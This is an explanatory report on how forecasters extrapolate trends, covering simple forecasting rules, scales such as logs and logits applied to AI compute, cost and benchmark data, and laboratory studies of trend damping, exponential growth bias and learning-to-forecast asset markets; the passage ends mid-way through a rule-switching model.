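# How forecasters extrapolate trends in technology and AI progress

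## What is a trend heuristic?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity from its own past values. A forecaster takes a series of measurements, such as the yearly price of a computer chip, looks for a pattern and projects it forward. The forecaster doesn't need a theory of why the quantity changes, but must assume that its past contains a usable pattern. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long review of the field, treats this assumption as the starting point for work with time series, and adds that nobody should expect to predict the future value exactly.

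A trend heuristic is a simple rule of thumb that turns the recent values of an indicator into a forecast. An indicator here is any measured quantity that people follow over time, such as a test score, a price or an amount of computing power. People can extrapolate without software. Someone who looks at a chart of AI test results and names a figure for next year has followed some procedure, even if they could not write it down. Engineers and statisticians often extrapolate more formally. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the analyst fits a line or curve to the historical data and extends it, and success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

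### The rules in words and symbols

Economists and psychologists describe such forecasts with a small set of rules. Most of the versions below come from *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012). Anufriev and Hommes took them from laboratory sessions in which people forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. Let L be the last observed value of the indicator, P the value before it, and F the forecast of the next one. Suppose the indicator's values so far are 100, 200 and 400, so L is 400 and P is 200.

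The naive rule repeats the last value (F = L), which gives 400. No other rule does better on average for a series whose changes are pure chance.

The adaptive rule starts from the forecaster's previous forecast, F′, and moves part of the way towards the latest value, L: F = F′ + w(L − F′), where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Someone who expected 300, saw 400 and uses a weight of 0.65 now forecasts 365, which is below the level the indicator has already reached. The rule's weakness is that its forecasts always trail an indicator that is climbing steadily. With w = 1, the adaptive rule becomes the naive rule.

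The trend-following rule adds a multiple of the last change to the last value: F = L + γ(L − P). The multiple γ (gamma) is the extrapolation coefficient. At γ = 1, the forecaster adds the full last change of 200 and forecasts 600. At γ = 0.4 the forecast is 480, and at γ = 1.3 it is 660. Anufriev and Hommes use these two coefficients for their weak and strong trend-followers.

The anchoring-and-adjustment rule also adds the last change, but it starts from the midpoint between the last value and a long-run reference level A: F = ½(A + L) + (L − P). When the series has been rising, this midpoint is lower than the last value. A forecaster who does not know the long-run level can use the average of all past values instead. Here that average is 233, so the midpoint is 317 and the forecast is 517. Psychologists often use the same name for something else. In the research that Petropoulos and colleagues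 review, people facing a rising series anchor on the last data point and adjust upwards for the trend, which this report calls the trend-following rule.

The final rule, constant growth, repeats the last ratio instead of the last difference: F = L × (L/P). The indicator doubled, so the forecast is that it will double again, to 800.

Apart from constant growth, the rules on this list have become fairly standard in economics. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026), a study of a simulated economy, still has firms forecast demand using the naive, adaptive, weak and strong trend-following, and anchor-and-adjustment rules.

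The gap between forecasts of 480 and 600 one step ahead widens over longer horizons. If a forecaster treats each forecast as the next observation, γ = 1 leads to 1,400 after five steps and constant growth leads to 12,800. With γ = 0.4, the amounts added at each step shrink (80, 32, 13) and the forecast levels off at about 533. With γ = 1.3, they grow (260, 338, 439). Forecasting less change than the shown trend implies is called damping, and a coefficient below 1 is the simplest way to produce it.

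### The scale is part of the rule

Except for constant growth, all of this arithmetic used an ordinary scale, where the step from 200 to 400 is twice as long as the step from 100 to 200. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so these two doublings are the same length and the series is a straight line.

A trend-follower who works with logarithms applies γ doublings to the last value instead of adding γ times 200. The forecast is then F = L × (L/P)^γ. Setting γ = 1 gives 800, so the constant-growth rule is the same as full trend-following on a log scale. The table shows both scales.

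| Rule | Ordinary scale | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 400 | 400 |
| Adaptive, w = 0.65, previous forecast 300 | 365 | 362 |
| Trend-following, γ = 0.4 | 480 | 528 |
| Trend-following, γ = 1 | 600 | 800 |
| Trend-following, γ = 1.3 | 660 | 985 |
| Anchoring-and-adjustment, average of past values | 517 | 566 |

A person who forecasts 600 has continued the trend in full if they think in amounts. If they think in doublings, they have damped it heavily, with a γ of about 0.58, because 600 is only one and a half times 400. It is impossible to tell which from the forecast alone, which makes it difficult to recover people's rules from their forecasts.

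Forecasters can also use other scales. Statisticians use the Box-Cox transformations, in which a parameter λ sets the scale, from no change at λ = 1 to the logarithm at λ = 0. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the values in between as a continuum from additive to multiplicative models. At λ = 0.5, which is equivalent to using square roots, full trend-following on the example gives about 669.

The scale also affects the uncertainty around a forecast. A range of one doubling either side of 800 is symmetric in logs, but in ordinary units it runs from 400 to 1,600, which is 400 below the forecast and 800 above it. A forecaster can convert the median, or middle forecast, directly back from logs, but converting the mean without a correction introduces an error.

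### Three sorts of AI indicator

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is a clear example of an indicator that grows by multiples. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The dashboard also expresses this as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. All three figures describe the same trend, and anyone who extends it by adding 0.7 orders of magnitude each year is using the constant-growth rule. An indicator can grow by different multiples in different years, though. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter by chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

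When prices fall by multiples, extrapolating them on an ordinary scale can quickly produce negative forecasts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) considers a hypothetical task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. If the most aggressive estimate of cost reduction holds, the price is $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Full trend-following in dollars would subtract another $45,000 in the second year and forecast a price of minus $40,000. In *Forecasting within limits*, Hyndman (2014) recommends the log scale as a simple way to keep forecasts positive. Those forecasts can still be wrong. The Epoch AI piece warns that the decline may slow, because models below some size may be too small for general agentic work (long tasks that a system carries out on its own).

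The forecaster also has to specify which price "the cost of AI" refers to. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models offering the best available trade-off between price and performance, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as the models grew and used more computation on each answer.

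Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate because they have a ceiling. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually scored from 0 to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simple account of how these scores change. They stay near zero while every task is too hard for the available models, rise roughly in line with capability once the tasks come within reach, and flatten near 100% when few tasks remain unsolved. This produces an S-shaped curve, so extending a straight line from its middle eventually predicts scores above 100%.

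*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, reported that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The company's previous model scored 83.0%. If we treat these as consecutive readings, full trend-following on the ordinary scale forecasts a next score of 112%, which is above the maximum of 100%.

The usual remedy is the logit scale, which replaces a score s, in percent, with ln(s/(100 − s)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The previous model got about 4.9 problems right for each one wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got about 41, or 8.3 times as many. Repeating that factor gives about 339 right for each one wrong, or a score of 99.7%. Trend-following with γ = 1 on a logit scale multiplies the ratio by the same factor each time, so the forecast can never cross the ceiling. Hyndman gives the general form,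 ln((x − a)/(b − x)), for an indicator x with any floor a and ceiling b.

Another reason to prefer the logit scale is that earlier studies, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of training compute. If compute grows by a constant multiple each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, and the logit of the score should too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) offers some practical support. It compares seven transformations and twelve prediction methods on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and its best method for filling in every missing score worked in logits. The test covered scores missing from the table, not future ones, so it bears only indirectly on trends.

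The logit scale has its own problems near 0% and 100%. It stretches differences there so much that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same model can differ by 1 to 3 points, which hardly matters at 50% but matters a great deal at 97%. A perfect score, such as GPT-6 Astra's 100% on one test of the ability to exploit software flaws, has no finite logit.

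The true ceiling may also be below 100%, for instance if the answer key contains errors, and estimating it from the curve is risky. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) fitted S-curves to the best scores from 2020 to 2025 and found a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A few months later, OpenAI reported a score of 96.0%. The same method gave a ceiling of 104% for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, although the maximum possible score is 100%.

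### A heuristic is not yet a bias

A heuristic is a procedure, while a bias is a systematic error, and establishing a bias requires outcomes as well as forecasts. The same rule can produce a large or small error depending on what happens. If the indicator that read 100, 200, 400 next reads 800, the person who forecast 480 was far too low. If it reads 450 instead, that person was close, and the constant-growth forecaster, who predicted 800, missed by 350.

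Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, gives a cleaner demonstration from two laboratory markets that differed only in whether higher forecasts pushed the price up or down. Higher forecasts tend to push the price up in a stock market, but they push it down when farmers who expect a good price produce more pigs. Hommes modelled the results with a population that gradually switches to whichever rule has recently forecast best. Trend-following did well and survived where higher forecasts pushed the price up, but the adaptive rule beat it and took over where they pushed the price down. Whether trend-following is a mistake therefore depends on the market.

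### How anyone could know a person's rule

Researchers cannot observe a rule directly. They have three kinds of evidence to infer it from.

The reason a forecaster gives is one kind of evidence about which heuristic they used. A sentence such as "I assumed it would keep doubling" shows both the rule and the scale it was applied on, which a single number can't do. But people tend to invent stories for random movements, and asking for reasons may change the forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues cite work by Goodwin in which people who had to document their reasons made fewer unnecessary changes to a computer's forecasts. This helps accuracy, but it means a researcher who asks for reasons may not see how people forecast when nobody asks.

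A person's rule can also be inferred from their forecasts, if there are enough of them. A researcher can write a general equation, F = α + βL + γ(L − P) + δF′, and find the coefficients that best reproduce the person's forecasts. Several of the rules above are special cases. The naive rule has β = 1 and zeros elsewhere, trend-following adds a positive γ, and the adaptive rule has β = w and δ = 1 − w. In one set of experiments that Anufriev and Hommes analyse, an equation of this form, estimated from 40 forecasts per person, described 63 of the 84 participants. These participants forecast two periods ahead, before the current price was known, so the coefficients do not necessarily apply to someone who forecasts the next value.

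The remaining kind of evidence comes from asking forecasters to pick one of several rules or models. In an experiment by De Baets and Harvey, which Petropoulos and colleagues summarise, people chose among models of differing quality, and their choices beat a simple average of the models' forecasts. They chose better when the models differed more in quality and the data were less noisy. In an earlier study by Lawrence and colleagues, however, participants were poor at picking good methods from a software menu. A choice shows which rule a person endorses from a list someone else wrote, which may not be the rule they would apply if given only a chart.

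## How do people continue a curve they are shown?

People who forecast from a chart tend to put the next values too low when the trend is rising and too high when it is falling. This tendency to forecast less change than the trend implies is called damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, trace the finding to several laboratory studies, including Eggleton (1982) and Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), and compare three explanations for it.

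The oldest explanation is under-adjustment. The forecaster takes the last point, or the average of the series, as an anchor and adjusts from it in the direction of the trend, but stops too soon. When the anchor is the last point, this is the trend-following rule with γ between 0 and 1.

Damping could also come from the mix of series in the experiment. In most of the early studies, each participant worked through many series, some rising and some falling. Someone who can't tell exactly how steep a noisy trend is may sensibly lean towards the average of the trends they have seen so far, which is nearly flat when rising and falling series are mixed. If so, the damping in these studies is largely a result of which series the researchers chose.

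Harvey and Reimers favour adaptation as the explanation. Outside the laboratory, growth tends to run into limits. An animal population or the use of a new technology grows faster at first, then slows and levels off. People who have seen such curves expect the slowdown before it shows in the data. Lawrence and Makridakis thought that damping reflected "a good deal of common sense", but that doesn't settle whether it improves forecasts of technology.

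The explanations make different predictions about trends that are shallow or already flattening. Under-adjustment can shrink to nothing there, but it can't make people forecast too much change. If people instead lean towards some typical trend, whether from the session or from life, they should forecast too much change when the trend they are shown is weaker than that. Nobody had demonstrated this anti-damping in noisy series before Harvey and Reimers.

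### Curves that speed up and curves that flatten

Their first experiment ran online and produced 793 sets of data, of which they analysed 662 after removing repeat participants and anyone who made extreme forecasts. Each participant played an adviser to a company and saw 20 charts, each with 50 past sales figures. For each chart, participants clicked to forecast the next eight figures, then saw the actual figures and a score.

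The curves followed the formula y = 50 + 300(x/50)^k, where y is the height on the screen in pixels and x runs from 1 to 50. The curve flattens as it rises when k is below 1, is a straight line when k is 1, and accelerates when k is above 1. Every curve ended at the same height. One group of participants saw mostly gentle shapes (k = 0.2, 0.4, 1, 1.5 and 2) and the other saw only accelerating ones (k = 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 and 2.25), so both groups forecast the curves with k = 1.5 and k = 2. Harvey and Reimers added random noise to the points on each curve, with a standard deviation of either 3 or 10 pixels.

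Forecasts counted as damped only if they drifted further from the underlying curve over the eight steps. Participants damped the curves with k = 1.5 and above. They anti-damped the two flattening curves at both noise levels. They also anti-damped the mildly accelerating curve with k = 1.25, but only when the noise was low and only in the group for which it was the gentlest curve. More noise generally made both errors larger, as one would expect if people rely more on past experience when the data are unclear.

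Both groups forecast the same two curves, but participants who had seen gentler shapes in their other charts forecast lower values, and the gap widened with every step ahead. Under-adjustment doesn't readily explain the difference between the groups, because the anchor and the adjustment both come from the series on the screen.

People could also land slightly above a flattening curve by extending it in a straight line from its end, without over-adjusting for anything. A test with straight lines rules out this explanation.

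### Straight lines

For the second experiment, Harvey and Reimers recruited 299 people in Britain and kept 243 in the analysis. They paid each participant the equivalent of about a dollar, with bonuses for accuracy, in case the unpaid volunteers in the first experiment had not tried hard enough. The charts used eight straight-line trends, with slopes from 0.6 to 6.2 pixels per step. One group saw the five shallowest and the other saw the five steepest, so both groups saw the trends with slopes of 3.0 and 3.8. The table gives the average slope of the forecasts for the noisier charts.

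| Slope of the line | Forecast slope, shallow set | Forecast slope, steep set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.20 | not shown |
| 1.4 | 1.87 | not shown |
| 2.2 | 2.28 | not shown |
| 3.0 | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.15 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | not shown | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | not shown | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | not shown | 4.89 |

Participants doubled the slope of the shallowest line and cut the slope of the steepest by about a fifth. If we treat a line's slope as the change to be continued, γ is the forecast slope divided by the slope shown, and it falls from 2.0 for the shallowest line to 0.79 for the steepest. For the line with a slope of 3.0, γ was 0.93 in one group and 1.17 in the other. With less noise the pattern was the same but weaker, and the forecast slopes for that line were 2.80 and 3.03 (γ of 0.93 and 1.01).

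A single extrapolation coefficient probably can't describe a person well, since the average coefficient changed from chart to chart within one session. A weighted average of the line's own slope and one fixed slope for each set describes the table better. In the shallow set, the forecasts are close to 60% of the line's own slope plus 40% of a slope of 2.3, which is near the set's average slope of 2.2. In the steep set, the best fit puts only about 42% of the weight on the line's own slope and the rest on a slope of 4.0, which is below the set's average of 4.6. People may also have brought in an expectation of gentler trends from outside the experiment, which would explain the lower figure, but five averages per group are weak evidence for that.

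### One chart per person

If damping comes only from the mix of charts people see, it should disappear when they see only one. The third experiment tested this with 1,265 people (965 after exclusions), who each made forecasts from a single series. The series was flattening (k = 0.2), straight or accelerating (k = 1.5). It rose or fell, had low or high noise, and was labelled "profits" or "losses".

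Participants still damped the straight and accelerating series, however Harvey and Reimers treated extreme forecasts. So the mix of charts in a session can change the amount of damping, but it isn't the whole cause. Participants also anti-damped the flattening series, but this result depended on which forecasters were excluded. It was significant under the main exclusion rule (p = 0.006), but not when only very extreme forecasters were left out (p = 0.12) or when everyone was included.

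That fragility matters because Harvey and Reimers reject under-adjustment on the basis of anti-damping, and most of their solid evidence for anti-damping comes from sessions with many charts, where the other charts also influenced forecasts. If the single-chart anti-damping is not real, people may both under-adjust on any chart and drift towards the trends they have just seen. Adaptation has the advantage of explaining all three experiments with one idea. But Harvey and Reimers had no separate measure of the growth rate that people regard as normal, so they could not predict how much damping to expect. Their instructions for the single chart also told participants that its trend came from real business data, which may have encouraged them to use what they knew about business.

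A 1983 experiment by Gideon Keren, which Harvey and Reimers describe, provides some independent support for adaptation. Keren gave people in Canada and Israel four years of simulated food prices that rose exponentially and asked for forecasts. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis, who had lived through much higher food-price inflation, damped it much less. The countries differ in other ways, but adaptation predicts a difference in this direction and under-adjustment does not.

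People also forecast higher values on the single charts when the data were labeled "profits" than when the same data were labeled "losses". The difference averaged about 2.5 pixels and grew with the horizon. People may have been optimistic, or assumed a company would act to stem its losses. Harvey and Reimers suggest separating the two explanations by using quantities nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions. Earlier studies had found more damping for falling series than for rising ones, but in this experiment people damped rising straight lines more than falling ones.

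### Exponential growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and researchers call this exponential growth bias. The errors become enormous because the correct continuation can be a hundred times the last value, whereas in the series above it was never far up the screen. Much of the work on this bias goes back to Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), who asked people to extrapolate series intuitively. In a well-known example, the values over five years are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They grow by a factor of about 2.72 a year, so the series should reach about 22,000 after another five years.

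Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a two-parameter model, which Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) set out in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people act as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account, and α reflects a general willingness to give large numbers, whatever the growth rate. When α is 1, β is the same as the extrapolation coefficient γ on a log scale.

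For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw the series as numbers and 0.04 when they saw it as a graph. If α is 1 and β is 0.20, the forecaster multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and expects about 400 after the five years rather than 22,000.

Seeing more data points made people's forecasts of exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students at Leiden the same stretches of growth as three, five or seven numbers. For example, some students saw 3, 20, 148, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Extrapolations from three numbers were about three times as high as those from seven. The students weren't reading the growth rate better, because β stayed near zero in every condition. Only α changed, which suggests that three widely spaced numbers simply prompted larger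 answers.

The result also bears on how people make their forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people judge growth from the first few differences between successive numbers, which are smaller when more numbers are shown. Gregory Jones had proposed that people fit the simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers such as x² and x³) that passes through the data. For the climb to 148, this method gives 737 from three numbers and 4,035 from seven, so more data should have raised people's answers, but their answers fell. Jones continued to defend a polynomial account, and Keren, replying to Jones, granted that it was less clear how people arrive at their underestimates than that they underestimate.

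People extrapolate growth much better when the series is inverted, for example to show the time between crimes, which falls as crime grows, instead of crimes per day. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students falling series and asked some of them for the value in 1980. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of this group answered about correctly. They asked the other students when the series would reach a given level, and the right answer was always 1980. Even the weaker forecasters in that group answered between 1980 and 1982.

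A likely reason is that most of the drop in a falling series has already happened. In the sequence 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, which should reach 3 after five more years, about 98% of the total drop is already visible, and a guess that is too low can miss by at most 3, because it can't go below zero. In the rising sequence 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, which should reach 22,026 after five more years, less than 1% of the rise is visible. The improvement is smaller if we measure error as a ratio, which can be the error that matters for a falling price. Someone with a β of 0.6 and an α of 1 forecasts about 20 instead of 3, which is only 17 units away but about seven times too high.

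Timmers and Wagenaar then showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, and asked which would reach the edge of the chart first. Both curves in each pair would reach it at the same time, but in 67% of the answers the students chose the curve that had started steeply and was flattening over the one that was accelerating. The flattening curve was the rising one in half of the charts, and its direction made almost no difference to the answers. This preference fits Harvey and Reimers's finding, decades later, that people forecast too little change for accelerating curves and too much for flattening ones.

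### How much survives the critique of 1975?

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) judged the Wagenaar and Sagaria study "seriously flawed", although researchers increasingly cite it. Its most striking results are therefore risky to repeat. For example, Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants in the study gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

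Those fractions would be hard to interpret even if the study had been sound, because five years of compounding magnify a modest error. In the series that ends at 148, a forecaster with a log-scale γ under 0.86 gives less than half the correct answer, and one with a γ under 0.54 gives less than a tenth. Someone who answers 2,000 falls in that bottom group, yet has forecast an average rise of 370 a year after a last rise of 93, which is strong anti-damping on an ordinary scale.

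The later papers by Timmers and Wagenaar can't independently confirm the 1975 estimates, since they come from the same research programme and use much the same task and model. Studies that used other methods give better support for the bias itself. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their average estimates were close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The study tested how people picture past growth, not how they forecast, but it asked about real growth rather than a made-up number series.

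Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told participants how fast a quantity was growing, so they didn't have to find the pattern themselves. In March 2020 they told 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities and none in mathematics or the sciences, that a country had 974 cases of a disease. They gave half the participants the daily growth rate and the other half the doubling time, and asked how many cases the country would have in 30 days.

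| Growth described as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600. The median answer of 15,000 is far closer to that than to a million. So the bias does not depend on the 1975 experiment, although its size varies too much between questions for a single percentage to describe it.

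Finding the rule behind a series and applying it both seem to cause errors in extrapolation. In older work, Wagenaar and Timmers separated these two steps and attributed most of the error to the first. The table counts against this, because Schonger and Sele gave their students the rule, and most of those who had to apply a growth rate of 26% were still wrong by a factor of more than sixty.

### Doubling times and log scales

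Doubling times helped because they let people count doublings instead of compounding a growth rate. A quantity that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, and the median answer of 256,000 corresponds to about eight doublings. At the slower rate, the median answer was slightly too high. Describing AI training compute as doubling every 5.2 months, rather than growing fivefold a year, should therefore lead people to different forecasts of the same trend.

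Schonger and Sele asked students how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 986,000. The median student said 8,600 when given growth rates and 82,000 when given doubling times, so doubling times helped only partly. Many students gave a smaller number than the difference between their own two forecasts, so errors in those forecasts don't fully explain the low answers. Ignorance of the bias doesn't explain them either, since 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group believed that most other participants had answered too low.

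Showing exponential growth on a log scale helps people forecast it, in roughly the way that stating a doubling time does in text. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment in which 122 people each forecast from 20 charts of a growing epidemic. They underestimated growth most on linear scales, especially when the epidemic was well advanced, and were more accurate on log scales. People also underestimate exponential growth less when they see a smooth curve instead of scattered points, perhaps because they sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic, whose percentage growth slows over time. People who know more mathematics make smaller errors.

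A log scale probably won't remove damping. It turns exponential growth into a straight line, and Harvey and Reimers found that people damp steep straight lines too. Even on the charts with less noise, participants continued the steepest line at only 87% of its slope. If someone did the same on a log chart with ten doublings still to come, they would forecast 8.7 doublings, and the forecast value would be too low by a factor of about 2.5. How steep a line looks also depends on the range of the axes, so stretching or squeezing the same log chart might change people's forecasts.

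## What happens when people forecast repeatedly and see their errors?

Participants in the chart experiments forecast a series and then moved on to another one or stopped. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, people forecast the same price series for dozens of periods. After each forecast, they see the actual price and earn more the closer they were. Their forecasts also help to set the price, as investors' expectations do in a real market, so a forecast that would otherwise be wrong can come true if enough people share it.

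Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, ran 14 experimental asset markets, and *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008) reports six more. In each market, six participants played advisers to large pension funds for 50 periods. Their only job was to forecast the price of a share, and a computer did the trading.

### How the forecasts set the price

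Each fund could hold a safe asset paying 5% a period or a share paying an average dividend of 3. The computer bought more of the share for a fund when its adviser expected a higher return from it, compared with the safe asset. It then set the price at which all the buying and selling cancelled out:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + average dividend + small random shock) ÷ (1 + interest rate)

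Without the shock, the price is (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05. If the average forecast is 60, the price is also 60. Economists call this the fundamental value, which is the dividend of 3 divided by the interest rate of 0.05. The price is always about 95% of the way from 60 to the average forecast, so an average forecast of 70 gives a price of 69.5, and an average forecast of 50 gives a price of 50.5.

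Today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's, so the participants had to forecast tomorrow's price before they knew today's. The latest price they had seen was yesterday's, so they were always forecasting two periods ahead.

The forecasters could see all past prices, their own past forecasts and their earnings. They also knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have worked out the share's value of 60. They knew that higher forecasts raised demand for the share, but they didn't know the pricing equation, how many other advisers there were or what the others were forecasting.

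For each period, a participant earned 50 × (1 − (error/7)²) cents, or nothing if the error was 7 or more. An error of 1 cost about a cent, and an error of 3.5 cost a quarter of the 50-cent maximum. Participants were therefore paid for predicting what the group would do, even if the group was wrong about the share's value.

Ten of the 2005 markets also contained computer traders, or "robots", who always forecast the fundamental value of 60. Their weight in the average forecast was 1 − exp(−d/200), where d is the distance of the last price from the fundamental value. This reflected the idea that more investors would bet on a return to the fundamental value when the price was far from it. The robots' weight was zero at a price of 60 and about 10% at 80, and it never went above 25%. If the last price and the participants' average forecast were both 80, the new price would be 77.2, compared with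 79.0 without the robots.

### Identical markets, different prices

Seven of the markets had the same design, with robots, a fundamental value of 60 and the same random shocks. If everyone had forecast 60, the price would have stayed within about 1 of it. Anufriev and Hommes describe three patterns in the actual prices. In two markets the price climbed slowly and almost steadily towards 60. In another two it kept swinging around a level near 60, and the swings hardly shrank. In two more it swung widely at first and then settled down.

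In the remaining market, the price swung moderately and then settled below 60 until period 41, when it suddenly fell. One participant, whose last five forecasts had all been between 55.00 and 55.40, had entered 5.25, probably meaning 55.25. That error alone lowered the price by nearly 8 under the pricing equation.

*The Heterogeneous Expectations Hypothesis* (Hommes, 2010) reports that the six participants in a market soon made similar forecasts, although they could not communicate. In one market where the price climbed slowly, the variance of the six forecasts fell below 1 after period 15, while the price was still well short of 60. In a market with large early swings, the variance fell from above 150 to below 5 during the first strong rise, then jumped when the price turned. Participants agreed most when the trend was clear, so their agreement did not show that they had found the right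 value.

The other 2005 markets were mostly less stable. Three had robots but a lower dividend, which put the fundamental value at 40, and their prices swung widely. Four had a fundamental value of 60 and no robots. One settled near 60, while the other three had large swings, in one case from almost 100 to almost 0. Participants could not enter forecasts above 100, which also kept the price below 100.

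### What happened when the ceiling rose to 1,000

The 2008 markets had no robots and no random shocks, and they accepted forecasts up to 1,000. Five of the six produced a large bubble. Assenza, Bao and colleagues (2014) note in *Experiments on Expectations in Macroeconomics and Finance* that the price sometimes passed ten times the fundamental value before it crashed. Since some of the 2005 markets also lacked robots, the higher limit on forecasts is the most likely reason these bubbles grew so large.

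In the theory of "rational bubbles", a price can rise above its fundamental value without anyone making a systematic mistake, as long as the excess grows at the rate of interest, which here would be 5% a period. Assenza and colleagues report that the price grew much faster than that in four of the six markets. They also describe a reanalysis by Hüsler and colleagues, who found that the growth rate tended to rise as the price moved further above 60, so growth was faster than exponential.

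This is consistent with the many experiments in which people underestimated exponential growth, because under the pricing equation a cautious forecast of the price two periods ahead can push up the price one period ahead.

Suppose the last two prices were 60 and 63, and everyone forecasts the price two periods ahead by adding 1.3 times the last change to the last price. They all forecast 66.9, which damps the trend, since a straight line through the two prices would reach 69. But the computer uses their forecasts to set the current period's price at 66.6, already above the straight line's 66. If they all apply the same rule again, the next price is 70.7, so their forecast of 66.9 was too low. The price changes have grown from 3 to 3.6 and then 4.1.

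### The rules people used

A simple linear equation described the forecasts of 63 of the 84 participants in the 2005 markets. Anufriev and Hommes report that it usually explained more than 80% of the variation in a person's forecasts. But prices often moved slowly, and a rule that stays near the last price will then fit almost anyone's forecasts, so the high percentage is less impressive than it sounds.

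The type of rule participants used differed between markets. In the two markets with a slow climb, five of the 12 participants used the adaptive rule. In the two with lasting swings, four of the 12 used a rule very close to anchoring and adjustment, with 60 as the long-run level. Trend-following was common in all the markets with swings, with estimates of γ from 0.4 to 1.3.

These coefficients are not comparable with those from the chart experiments. Continuing a straight line for two periods adds the last change twice, which gives a γ of 2. Even the strongest trend-followers projected only about 65% of the straight-line change, and the weakest projected 20%.

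Each rule would also produce a different price pattern if everyone used it. Anufriev and Hommes prove in *Online Appendix for Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes* that the adaptive rule always brings the price smoothly to its fundamental value of 60. Trend-following brings the price to that value only if γ is below 1.05, which is 1 plus the interest rate. The price approaches 60 smoothly when γ is 0.4, but from about 0.64 it overshoots and swings before settling, and above 1.05 the swings grow. The anchoring-and-adjustment rule, with 60 as its anchor, produces swings that shrink by only about 2% a period, so small random shocks can keep them going.

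This may explain the three patterns, but it doesn't explain why six people in one market settled on the adaptive rule while six others, with the same instructions, followed trends. It also treats each person's rule as fixed, though some people seem to have changed theirs.

In a market where the price kept rising and falling, one participant used the last price as the forecast until period 24, which works badly in such a market. From period 25 this person followed the trend, but went back to repeating the last price for a period or two at a time when a turn seemed due. Another participant, in a different market, forecast 60, the correct fundamental value, for the first four periods, but most of the group forecast less and the price came out much lower. This person then switched to following the trend and, towards the end, began to anticipate some of the turns.

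Not everyone responded to errors so readily. One participant in a market with shrinking swings followed the trend strongly almost throughout, despite very large errors and low earnings whenever the price turned, and became more cautious only in the last four periods. Anufriev and Hommes identified these changes by looking at graphs of the forecasts, so the changes illustrate that people can switch, but Anufriev and Hommes did not estimate how many did.

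### A model of people switching rules

To explain all the markets at once, Anufriev and Hommes built a heuristic switching model, in which rules that have recently forecast well gain users. It contains four rules, with coefficients taken from the estimates for individual participants:

| Rule | Forecast of the price two periods after the last observed one |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × this rule's previous forecast |
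| Weak trend-following | last price + 0.4 × last change |
| Strong trend-following | last price + 1.3 × last change |
| Anchoring-and-adjustment | ½ × (average of all past prices + last price) + last change |

Each rule has a weight, n, which we can read as the share of people using it. The four weights add up to 1, and the price depends on the weighted average of the four forecasts. After every new price, the model gives each rule a score, U:

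U(now) = −(error)² + η × U(before)

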